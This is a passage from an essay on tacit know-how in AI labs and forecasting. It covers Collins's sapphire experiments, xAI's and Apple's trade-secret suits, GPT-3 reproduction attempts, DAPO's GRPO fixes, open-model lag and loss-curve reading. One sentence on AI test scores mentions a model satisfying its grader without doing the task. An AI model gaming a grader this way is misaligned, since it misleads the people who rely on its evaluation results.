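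Tacit knowledge can also become explicit through scientific understanding. Once someone works out why an unnoticed habit matters, she can describe it, and others can learn it without visiting her. The 2020 experiment did this for PPO. It also produced a new claim, that small details of the code can matter more than the published idea. A forecaster can apply this claim when reading about a new algorithm.

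Knowledge can also spread while it remains tacit. People who move between labs carry their habits with them, until a whole community shares habits that nobody can put into words. Forecasters would have trouble tracing this spread because there is no statement of the knowledge to find. They would see only that more labs had reached the same level, and might wrongly credit a published idea or a larger budget.

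Finally, someone builds the knowledge into equipment, and a user can get the result by switching it on. In 2001, Collins thought the sapphire measurement was heading this way. In AI, free software libraries package much of this knowledge, and PPO's once obscure tricks are now default settings. Packaging can change a forecast abruptly, because the number of groups able to do something no longer depends on how many experts there are to visit. Packaging is also easy to observe, since anyone can check whether a working library exists.

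### Knowing that something can be done

Glasgow's physicists accepted the Russian results after only a few days in Moscow, about a year before they measured a high Q themselves and without having seen anyone else measure one. They still believed the results after wasting three weeks on the inferior crystal, and after Checkhov admitted he had been wrong about it. Collins remarks that the same events would almost count as disproof of a paranormal claim.

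The belief affected the work because a physicist whose experiment keeps failing must decide whether she is doing it badly or the result is not there to find. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a method can work, and that if it can, each month's attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. After ten failed months, she should put the chance that it can work at about 26 per cent, and after twenty at about 11 per cent. She would probably give up at some point during those months. A colleague who knows that another group has succeeded can blame his own technique, and at any point has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding within the next ten months. One physicist told Collins much the same about the helium–neon laser, which takes great patience to line up: "Once you know it will go you can do it."

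"Moscow has measured 4 × 10⁸" takes one line to write and requires no skill to understand. It also implies that other groups can probably get there if they persist. The corresponding statement from an AI lab might be that a new kind of training has let a model finish week-long programming projects. A forecaster who learned this would know that the ability is within reach of present methods, and could concentrate on when the lab will release the model and how soon its rivals will catch up. An insider's advantage lasts only from the first internal result until the lab reveals the secret by announcing the model.

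The forecaster still has to decide whether to believe it. The Glasgow group's trust in Checkhov rested partly on impressions of character, since its leader said that "you either trust them or you don't". But the leader also described how Checkhov would say that a particular change would make the reading worse, and when the group tried it, the reading got worse. During a week beside the apparatus, they could check many of his small predictions immediately. This gave them reason to trust him about sapphire, though hardly about physics in general.

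A high reading from an honest group like the Russians was also likely to be right because many faults make a crystal seem to ring for too short a time, but very few make it seem to ring for too long. AI test scores lack this safeguard, since a model may score too high because its training data contained the questions or because it found a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. An insider's confidence in a surprising score is therefore weaker evidence than the Russians' confidence in a high Q. Collins was also describing a case that ended well. The Glasgow group would have lost years if they had shown the same loyalty to a mistaken colleague, and a forecaster who spends a pleasant week at a lab may come away just as convinced of something false.

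Collins suggested that scientists should publish how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, a group needs 17 months and about 165 day-long runs for its first success, but later manages most new samples in about seven two-hour runs. Papers usually omit such figures because, as Collins says, they would look like weakness. They would be valuable for AI, and lab staff could state them without revealing any method. If a lab's first success with a new kind of training took forty failed runs and the next took three, a forecaster could infer that the lab has largely mastered it and can probably extend it soon.

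### Secrecy, hiring and the courts

AI labs have more reason to stay silent than most academic physicists, because a rival could turn a disclosure into a product within months. Governments have begun to push for disclosure, and California now requires AI companies to disclose what they train their models on. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, Elon Musk's xAI asked for an injunction against the law, a district court refused, and the state has urged the appeals court to uphold the refusal.

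Employees also take secrets with them when they leave. In many American states, a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job elsewhere. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains that California rejects this argument because it would act as a ban on joining a competitor. The former employer has to show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret. An engineer may therefore take her skill and memories to a competitor, and only certain uses of them are unlawful.

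xAI tested these limits. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had stolen secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. In its complaint, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes it, the company said that he had admitted this in writing. Li denies wrongdoing. A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. It alleged that Li had copied source code to a personal cloud account, and that a second engineer had sent source code and other confidential material from his work laptop to a personal device. These allegations concern files, which are explicit knowledge inside xAI and unavailable to anyone outside.

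A third part of the complaint concerned a finance executive and xAI's data centres. OpenAI's lawyers argued in their *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that having access to secrets is not the same as misusing them. They also pointed out that, although xAI claimed the executive had called its data centre operations the "secret sauce", the words it quoted from him referred to the data centre team. If he meant the people, what he valued could not have been in any document, and OpenAI could lawfully acquire it by hiring them.

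Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes her finding that allegations "about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent". Li had never worked at OpenAI. xAI had obtained a court order that temporarily barred him from taking a role there, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Tishler points out that this success made it harder for xAI to argue that OpenAI had used anything Li knew.

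The amended complaint shifted its focus away from files. *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026) reports that it focused on a presentation Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, and on techniques he understood for reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. OpenAI had earlier said that the presentation never took place. xAI was now describing knowledge that a person could convey by talking, probably a mix of facts about methods and skill in using them. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again. She held that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her concern that a different ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they asked.

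Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, has gone better for the company that lost the staff, though it concerns consumer devices rather than model training. According to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026), Apple says its former employees and suppliers gave away product designs, manufacturing methods and information about suppliers. Apple accuses one engineer of downloading dozens of files after he had left, including a collection of more than 1,000 pages. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple later said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information.

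In October, OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged Apple trade secrets while the lawsuit continues (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026). The judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI has in turn accused a former employee of taking confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

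These cases are mostly about files, partly because a download leaves a record and a lawyer can attach the document to a complaint. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the law professor Mark Lemley says that OpenAI is allowed to hire hundreds of Apple's staff in California, but would be in trouble if they brought confidential documents and it used them. The suits are therefore a poor guide to how much of a lab's advantage is in its files and how much is in its people. Tishler adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether a rival's model uses a stolen method, so some transfers of knowledge may never lead to a suit.

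Most of the material in dispute would also be of little use to a forecaster. Source code would help a competitor train a model, but on its own it reveals little about what the next model will be able to do. Plans for unreleased products would be more useful, and so would a lab's judgment of how its next model compares with a rival's. In its amended complaint, xAI alleged that OpenAI knew its coming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" with Grok 4 on complex reasoning. xAI had an interest in saying so, and the court never tested the claim. But a few people at OpenAI would have known how the two models compared, and any of them could have told a forecaster in a sentence.

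## What attempts to reproduce frontier models reveal about unpublished know-how

Outsiders' attempts to reproduce a published model are evidence of how much the original lab left unsaid. If a group with enough computing power follows the published account and fails, the account was missing something. If the group later succeeds without contact with the original lab, outsiders could work out the missing part or find a substitute. The Glasgow physicists measured a high Q only after a colleague from Moscow had worked beside them, so we can't tell from their case how long they would have needed alone. AI companies seldom send staff to help a rival, so attempts to copy their models are better evidence of how long outsiders need without help.

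It is hard to rule out contact between the lab attempting a reproduction and the lab that built the original model. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. A lab can also train its model on a rival model's answers, which raises its scores without teaching its staff how the rival lab works. And a failed reproduction may have causes other than missing know-how, such as poorer data or too little money for a second try.

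### The attempts to copy GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 but did not release the model or its training software. A team at Meta was the first outside group to set out to match GPT-3 and publish a model of the same size. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented that model, OPT-175B, about 23 months after OpenAI's paper. The team took most of the design and settings from the GPT-3 paper, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run, and trained on 992 processors.

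Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 standard language tests, did worse on three and gave erratic results on the rest. It fell further behind on average when the prompt included examples. One shortfall, on the reading test MultiRC, may have had nothing to do with the model. The Meta team ran OpenAI's own model through OpenAI's paid service and still could not reproduce OpenAI's published score. They suspected that the two companies had set up the test differently, so some of the missing know-how may have been about measuring models rather than training them.

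Meta also published a record of how hard the work was, as Collins had wanted physicists to do. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced the release of the full logbook, 114 pages of notes by the engineers who kept the training run going. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones, and the team swapped out over 100 machines. At the best speed Meta reported, the processors could have done the whole computation in about 34 days, a little over half the time the run took.

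The loss also shot up repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that they could recover by going back to a saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate. They noticed that when the loss shot up, a scaling factor that the software uses to keep very small numbers from vanishing tended to drop to zero, and the values in the model's last layer tended to spike. After that, they restarted only from copies where the factor was at least 1 and the last-layer values fell afterward. They also tried switching to a simpler training algorithm partway through, which did not help. Resetting the scaling factor sometimes rescued the run, and a newer version of one of their software libraries eased the problem in the last layer. OpenAI's paper had not explained how its team dealt with such instability. Meta's engineers found a workable solution by trial and error, and it can be described in two sentences.

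### Why the copies fell short

Yang (2023), in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, judged the results more harshly than Meta had. He counted a model similar in size to GPT-3 or larger as a failure if it did not match the scores in OpenAI's original paper. By that standard, OPT-175B failed, and so did BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer. Google's PaLM succeeded, but it had 540 billion parameters and Google kept it private.

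Much of Yang's explanation concerns data. OpenAI and Google each used a classifier to remove poor web pages, a step that the OPT and BLOOM teams left out. Neither company revealed the details of how it prepared its text. Meta warned in its paper that the Pile, one of OPT's main sources, was full of duplicates, and Yang thought that many had survived the cleaning. BLOOM's text relied too heavily on academic datasets. PaLM was trained on more than twice as much text as any of the other models.

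Yang gives an example from BLOOM that resembles the laser builders' short leads, except that this unnoticed habit did harm. In early experiments, BLOOM's team used a number format that cannot hold very large values, and they added an extra layer to keep training stable. They kept the layer when they switched to a format with a wider range for the final run, although Yang thinks the new format made it unnecessary. Other researchers had found that such a layer makes a model worse at tasks for which it has seen no examples.

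Yang's list consists of plausible guesses, because the models differed in a dozen ways at once and nobody had trained a second OPT-175B with better filtering to see what changed. One run needed about a thousand processors for at least two months, and Yang thought outsiders would probably have matched GPT-3 if they could have afforded to try many settings. Some users' complaints about the copies were also a little unfair, because the users were comparing them with the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling by then, which was much better than the 2020 original.

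If Yang is right about repeated tries, a lab's unspoken know-how is worth roughly what another team would spend on failed runs. By rough estimates from the time, an experienced lab used at least as much compute on preliminary experiments as on the final run, while a team learning from scratch might have needed ten times the final run's compute. OPT-175B's final run cost about $1.7 million, so at that scale experience would have saved up to $15 million, which would matter far more to a university than to Meta.

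### Data, money and will

Most of the 23 months probably had little to do with missing know-how. Meta's team went from starting the project to having a trained model in about 78 days and published about four months later, so well over a year had passed before they began. Waiting also made the project cheaper. GPT-3's final training run probably cost around $12 million, though it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $33 million. OPT-175B cost much less, mainly because newer chips did more work for the same price.

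DeepMind moved much faster. In December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, it finished training Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on most tests. It announced Gopher only a year later, so publication dates make DeepMind look about a year further behind than it was. DeepMind's staff had started enlarging their language models before the paper appeared, and GPT-3 gave the company another reason to do so. Gopher was not clearly an independent discovery, however, because one of its senior researchers had come from OpenAI in 2019.

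Google could have paid for a model of GPT-3's size in 2020 but seems to have been less interested in building one, and its PaLM model did not appear until April 2022. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, was keen to build one but had no money. It trained a 20-billion-parameter model on donated processors, using about 30 per cent of the computing that GPT-3 took, and the result did not match GPT-3.

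A lack of know-how held back teams trying to reproduce frontier models, though probably less than the cost of computing did. OpenAI had not described the software that split GPT-3's training across its processors. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA filled this gap in 2021 by publishing a method that worked at a similar scale, with free code called Megatron-LM. The teams behind OPT-175B, BLOOM and EleutherAI's model all built on it.

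### How DAPO closed a gap of 17 points

Another case separates the role of know-how from that of money and motivation much more clearly, because the outsiders had plenty of both and started from the same model as the lab they were copying. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an account of R1, a model it had taught to reason by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had also tried its method on Qwen2.5-32B, a freely downloadable model from Alibaba, which then scored 47 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students.

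A team from the Chinese company ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong applied DeepSeek's published algorithm to the same Alibaba model and scored 30% on the AIME (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *DAPO*). Their model solved about nine of the 30 problems, compared with about fourteen for DeepSeek's. Several other groups had had similar trouble, and Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details.

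The algorithm, GRPO, works by comparing a model's answers with one another. In this experiment the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program gave each answer a reward *R* of 1 if the final number was right and −1 if it was not. The software then calculated each answer's advantage *A*:

A = (R − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

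Yu and colleagues added five changes to this procedure, one after another, and measured the score each time.

| Change | Instruction | Score after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Use GRPO as published | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Ignore answers that the length limit cut off | 36 |
| Clip-higher | Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Deduct more as an answer approaches the limit | 41 |
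| Token-level loss | Weight every token equally, however long its answer | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | Skip problems where all the answers are right or all are wrong | 50 |

Two of the changes concern long answers. The software cut answers off at 20,480 tokens and penalised them by default, so the model could lose points for sound but unfinished reasoning. The team first removed these penalties by leaving cut-off answers out of training. It later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to one point at the limit.

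Clip-higher changes a limit that GRPO inherits from PPO. In each round, training stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise freely because its limit would be 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1. The model therefore had little chance to learn unusual steps, and for some problems its answers became nearly identical. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28 per cent and left the lower one alone, since loosening that would have driven rare tokens to zero. The rare token's cap rises only from 0.012 to 0.0128, but the difference compounds. If its probability rose by the maximum every round, it would reach 0.5 in 16 rounds instead of 22.

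GRPO also gives each answer the same weight. A token in a 10,000-token answer therefore counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, so GRPO barely penalizes a long stretch of gibberish. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point, but the team found that it made training steadier.

The last change gave the biggest gain. When all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all 16 are wrong, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As the model improved, it got all 16 answers right on more problems, so less of each batch was useful. Yu and colleagues threw out both kinds of problem and kept drawing new ones until they had a full batch. The model had to write more answers in each round, but it needed fewer rounds and reached the same scores sooner.

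### What the 17 points consisted of

The finished model scored 50, three points more than DeepSeek's, with half as many training steps, and the result came less than two months after DeepSeek's paper. The team also published its code and data. Instructions that fit in a small table were enough to make up for whatever DeepSeek had left out. This is good evidence that the missing know-how, or at least an adequate substitute for it, was relational.

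Reproducing a result shows that unpublished know-how can be replaced, but not what that know-how was. DeepSeek's engineers may not have used any of these five changes. Yu and colleagues needed only half as many steps, which suggests that the two recipes differed. DeepSeek's staff, if persuaded to talk, might have listed different changes.

The scores also do not show exactly how much each change contributed. The team added the changes in one order, so dynamic sampling might have contributed more or less than eight points on its own. The paper gives a single result for each stage, so a difference of one or two points could be luck. The comparison also leaves out other choices. Yu and colleagues dropped a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, and they rewrote their 17,000 training problems so that every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer was 11 − 2√6, for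 example, the new version gave the form of the answer as k − m√n and asked for k + m + n, which is 19. The grading program therefore did not have to recognise the many ways of writing the same expression. A team that skipped this step might have trained on wrong grades without noticing.

The team also didn't write down how to find such changes. The paper lists five that worked but doesn't say how many failed. The researchers admit that even when careful analysis gave them good reason to expect an improvement, the results would "frequently diverge from the anticipated trajectory". They relied on watching several curves during each run, including the length and variety of the answers. The reward on the training problems often had little to do with accuracy on new ones. Someone on the team had to look at those curves and decide what to try next. Readers don't acquire that ability from the paper,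 and it may have been why the team succeeded where other groups were still struggling.

### Whether the fixes work elsewhere

Later experiments found that only some of the fixes carry over to other models and tasks. *VL Norm* (2025) tested them on a 3-billion-parameter model using CountDown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Adding dynamic sampling to the paper's own method raised the score from 0.847 to 0.913. Neither of the length changes helped, although together they had added nine points in the original experiment. Ignoring cut-off answers led to the longest answers, probably because nothing discouraged the model from running over. In a wider comparison across two kinds of task and two model sizes, weighting all tokens equally gave an average of 0.672, slightly below the 0.680 for GRPO's original weighting.

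*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) likewise found that equal weighting consistently made answers longer but not necessarily more accurate. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, recommends dynamic sampling as the one idea to take from DAPO for mathematics.

Dynamic sampling probably works across projects because the reason for it follows from GRPO's formula. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, whatever the model or task. The benefit of the length changes varies between projects because it depends on how often answers hit the limit and what else discourages long ones. Only dynamic sampling gives a forecaster something close to a general claim about training, and even then he can't calculate from the formula how many points it will add.

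"Token-level loss" also means different things in different papers and software libraries, according to the guide. An engineer who reads about it in DAPO and switches on a similarly named option may be running a different calculation from the one in the paper. The instruction is explicit, but she may still have to ask someone what it means in practice.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Few reproductions are as well documented as DAPO. A broader measure is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models, which companies offer only as a service. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures this lag with an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, compared with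 three between January 2023 and October 2025. If the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier model, the 2026 average would be six months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured the lag from the release dates of individual models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November 2026, because it matched a closed model that Anthropic had released in early September. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out. Raschka finds that several other major open releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

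How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete, with closed models handling tasks about 1.7 times as long. *How far behind are open models?* compared tests with public and private questions and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. If so, the estimate from private questions is closer to the truth, and open models are catching up less than their public test scores suggest.

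These figures measure how long a second well-equipped lab takes to reach the same score by some method, not when the first lab's know-how becomes public. Even if the first lab's staff never tell anyone what they did, their silence will protect its lead for only a few months. Open-weight developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek are skilled labs with secrets of their own, and downloading a model's parameters does not reveal how its makers chose the data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its data.

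Part of the lag comes from computing power, since many open developers have less of it than the leading American companies and would trail them even with the same know-how. But the lag is measured from a closed model's release, so it leaves out any time the developer had the model before then. If a lab uses a model privately for six months and an open rival matches it four months after release, the lab has been ahead for ten months.

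For most of those ten months, a frank conversation with one of the lab's engineers could tell a forecaster about abilities that nobody outside the lab had seen. Such information would help a lot in forecasting next year's models but much less in forecasting those of 2031. If lags stay anywhere near this short, other labs will, well before then, have matched whatever the engineer keeps secret today.

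## Somatic knowledge in the eye, hand and brain of model builders

The DAPO team's skill at reading training curves, which its paper doesn't teach, may be partly somatic. If so, the way human bodies and brains work makes the skill hard to explain, so the team isn't keeping it secret and a more patient interviewer would not learn much more.

### Why Collins counts limits of the brain as somatic

In Collins's example of typing, the limit is attention, because a practised typist's fingers move faster than she can consciously choose keys. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, took facts like this to show that expertise isn't a matter of following rules. Collins accepts the fact but thinks it concerns only people. In passages that *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes, he writes that it "does not bear on the way knowledge works" and that such limits have "nothing to do with the task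 as a task".

Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, because they lose track of the digits. A pocket calculator does the same multiplication at once, so the difficulty must come from the person. Collins reasons the same way about typing and balancing a bicycle. He regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so he expects that engineers could in principle reproduce whatever it does in these tasks.

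People also miss things because they can't attend to everything at once. Henry, the physician who reviewed Collins's book for the Polanyi Society's journal, filmed doctors and patients, then interviewed them as they watched the recording. A few doctors mentioned adjusting their tone of voice. Patients rarely mentioned it, although other studies link a doctor's tone to how satisfied patients are. Henry suggests that Collins might call this somatic, since a patient who is talking and trying to remember her symptoms may have no attention left for tone.

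Charles Lowney, the journal's other reviewer, thought Collins made bodily skill too mechanical, because a fighter may respond to an unfamiliar blow in a way that is both new and right. Collins replied that a fighter could also win by clubbing his opponent with a bat, and that only a shared standard makes this the wrong move. An engineer likewise uses both her eye for a wobbling curve and her colleagues' standards when deciding whether to stop a run.

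### Data, bugs and cables

Practitioners have described several skills that might be somatic, though mostly in anecdotes. In a 2019 guide to training neural networks, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, advised starting by looking at the data. He described spending hours scanning thousands of examples for patterns, and remarked that the brain is good at this. He once noticed duplicates, and another time corrupted images and labels. Nobody measured how many faults he missed. Software can now find exact duplicates in collections too large for anyone to read, so a human reader is most useful for noticing kinds of faults that nobody has yet written a filter for.

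An experienced debugger may also suspect a particular cause before she can say why. Such a hunch can be half right, as an example from Google's 2022 report on its PaLM model shows. The loss of the largest model jumped about 20 times during training. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data, and the jump did not recur. Someone who suspected bad batches would have been half right, because the jumps came from the combination of particular data and a particular state of the model. When the team trained on the same batches from a different saved copy, the loss did not jump.

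Handling processors and cables is the most obviously physical part of building models. A technician may know by feel whether a connector is properly seated, much as the Glasgow physicists learned how much grease a thread needed. This skill keeps a cluster running, but few researchers need it, and software now handles much of the response to failures. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, most of them due to hardware. Automation handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times, though people presumably still had to replace the broken parts.

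### Reading a loss curve

Reading loss curves is the best documented of these skills. The engineer sees a line that falls steeply at first and then flattens. It is jagged because each point is the loss on one batch and some batches are harder than others, so she usually looks at an average over many steps. She compares the line with what she remembers of earlier runs.

She then makes a prediction, often without putting it into words. If the loss has jumped, she judges whether it will come down by itself; if it has been creeping upwards, whether this is noise or the start of a failure; and if it has gone flat, whether more training is worth paying for. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, a paper from the chip company Cerebras, point out that teams rely on human judgment and vague criteria for such decisions. Meta, for example, reported that the loss curves for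 Llama 2 showed no sign of saturation, but didn't explain how to recognise it.

A second curve, showing the loss on examples that engineers keep out of training, can help. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) gives a small example in which the training loss fell from 1.81 to 0.16 over the whole run. The loss on the held-out images was lowest around the fourth to sixth pass through the data, and then rose to 1.13. Accuracy on those images slipped only from 74.8 to 73.6 per cent between the sixth pass and the ninth, so someone watching only accuracy would have seen little reason to stop. The loss rose because the model was giving more probability to its wrong answers. If it gives the right label a probability of 10 per cent, the loss on that image is 2.3, and at 1 per cent it is 4.6, though the answer is equally wrong in both cases.

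How soon the engineer learns whether she was right depends on what she predicted. A jump in the loss usually subsides or gets worse within hours, but she can't check a forecast of the final loss until the run ends. If she expects a run to fail and goes back to a saved copy, nobody learns whether it would have recovered. Her record then contains only the runs she allowed to continue, which makes her warnings hard to score. A lab could correct this on small, inexpensive models by letting some of the runs she expects to fail continue to the end.

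Karpathy warned that people are tempted to stop training when the held-out loss seems to level off, although networks keep improving for surprisingly long. He learned this by accident when he left a model training over the winter break and found in January that it had reached the best results then known.

### How software took over the reading

The simplest automatic rule stops a run when the held-out loss has not improved for a set number of checks. Google's tuning service, Vizier, can stop a run that falls behind the median of earlier runs at the same point. A third method fits a curve to the first part of a run and extends it to the end. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) traces this work to 2014, and adds that simple predictors based on early values can sometimes compete with more complex ones that learn from past runs.

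The software can be very accurate on small models. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 small image classifiers for up to 15 passes through the data. They gave a prediction program each run's settings and measurements from its first five passes, then tested it on settings left out of its training. For one type of network, its forecasts of final accuracy were off by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 26.9 for always guessing the mean. Across all six combinations of network and dataset, its forecasts explained 92 to 99 per cent of the variation in final accuracy. Given a randomly chosen failing run and a randomly chosen successful one, it would rate the failing one as riskier at least 99 per cent of the time.

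The program also used information that an engineer can't see in a loss curve, such as how consistently successive batches pushed the model's parameters in the same direction. Adding such measurements to the curves helped in all six cases, though in some the gain was too small to matter. The program also had the advantage of knowing the learning rate and other settings. For the same type of network, adding these to the curves cut the average error from about 7.5 points to 4.0.

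The program was much worse at predicting exact scores on a new set of images. When Naik and colleagues applied a predictor trained on one set to another, its average error rose to 31 points, about eight times that of a predictor trained on the second set. It could still tell the better runs from the worse ones fairly well. The researchers chose many settings near the border between success and failure, so their error rates may not hold for an ordinary project. They offer the method as help for people deciding how to use computing time, and do not recommend letting it end runs by itself. They compared it with simpler statistical methods but not with engineers, so the experiment shows that software can do this job, but not whether it does it better than an experienced engineer.

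Bergsma and colleagues worked with language models, and their software did pick up a fault well before they could have seen it in the ordinary curve. Loss curves from models of different sizes have different heights, so the team divided each curve by its final value:

ℓ(t) = L(t) / L(T)

Here L(t) is the loss at step t and L(T) the loss at the end. If a small model has a loss of 2.75 at some point and finishes at 2.50, ℓ is 1.10 at that point. A larger model that will finish at 2.00 should then have a loss of 2.20 at the same fraction of its run. If its loss is 2.25, something may be wrong. The team did not yet know the larger run's final loss, so it chose the value that best lined up the two curves between 25 and 50 per cent of the way through.

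The curves match only if the models share three things: the same schedule for changing the learning rate, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and the same value of τ, which is roughly the fraction of the run over which the training algorithm averages its updates:

τ = B / (ηλD)

B is the number of tokens in a batch, D is the number in the whole run, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters.

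The test came when the team trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The ordinary loss curve, even when smoothed, showed a rise only after 90 per cent of the run. Comparison with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had begun to go wrong at about 60 per cent, or about 125 billion tokens earlier in a run of roughly 420 billion. With this earlier date, the engineers noticed that the trouble had started when the job restarted on a different allocation of machines. Otherwise they might have looked for repeated data late in the run. They traced the trouble to a numerical error that occurred only when the software divided batches in certain ways, fixed it and resumed from before the fault.

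The same method corrects a natural mistake in choosing settings, which is to pick the unfinished run with the lowest loss so far. If the settings change τ, the loss curves have different shapes and can cross later. In one set of runs at 1.7 billion parameters, choosing by current loss failed, but a choice made after 30 per cent of training, based on predicted final loss, came very close to the best result. In a set at 3.3 billion parameters, the same was true after only 10 per cent.

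### Inferring experts' rules from what they do

Naik's predictor learned from how runs ended, so it did not need to imitate an engineer. A lab that wants to know what its engineers respond to could instead study their decisions. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutors. They used short online lessons with primary-school pupils, each ending in a mistake. For every mistake, they had one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide.

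Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of these lessons, with both replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It returned lists of steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. They then had GPT-4o reply to 122 new mistakes using different guides, and had the same model score the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded.

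| Source of the reply | Average score compared with GPT-4o without a guide |
|---|---|
| Expert tutors' own replies | +0.04 |
| GPT-4o with steps it wrote without seeing lessons | +0.43 |
| GPT-4o with the guide from interviews | +0.47 |
| GPT-4o with steps inferred from lessons | +0.72 |

In a second experiment, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics wrote replies. Those without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, those with the interview guide scored 0.43 points below, and those with the inferred steps scored about the same as the experts.

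The inferred steps helped, but they may not be the rules that the experts used. GPT-4o's replies scored well above the experts' own, which would be surprising if both came from the same rules. The experts' rules might still work better when a machine follows them consistently. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built simple formulas that imitated clinicians' diagnoses, and most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians, because a formula applies a policy more consistently than a person does.

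Other results count against this. General tutoring tips from a college website scored as well overall as the inferred steps, though lower on usefulness. The inferred steps' clearest gains over the interview guide were in caring, and many novices using them simply opened with a phrase such as "Good try". Much of the list also came from GPT-4o's training rather than the lessons, since GPT-4o achieved more than half of the gain without seeing any lessons. The experts scored barely higher than GPT-4o with no guide, so high scores may reflect a manner that experts don't particularly aim for. Eight experienced tutors did broadly agree with GPT-4o's scores, but less closely on usefulness than on caring.

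A more direct test would be whether the rules predict what an expert will do next, especially where the rules differ from the ordinary advice. A lab could run this test on its own records by showing a language model past loss curves and an engineer's response to each, then asking it to predict her next decisions. A forecaster would care more about whether the inferred rules also predict how the runs turn out, because he could then use them even if the engineer never thought in those terms.

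### How much of a lab's work is somatic

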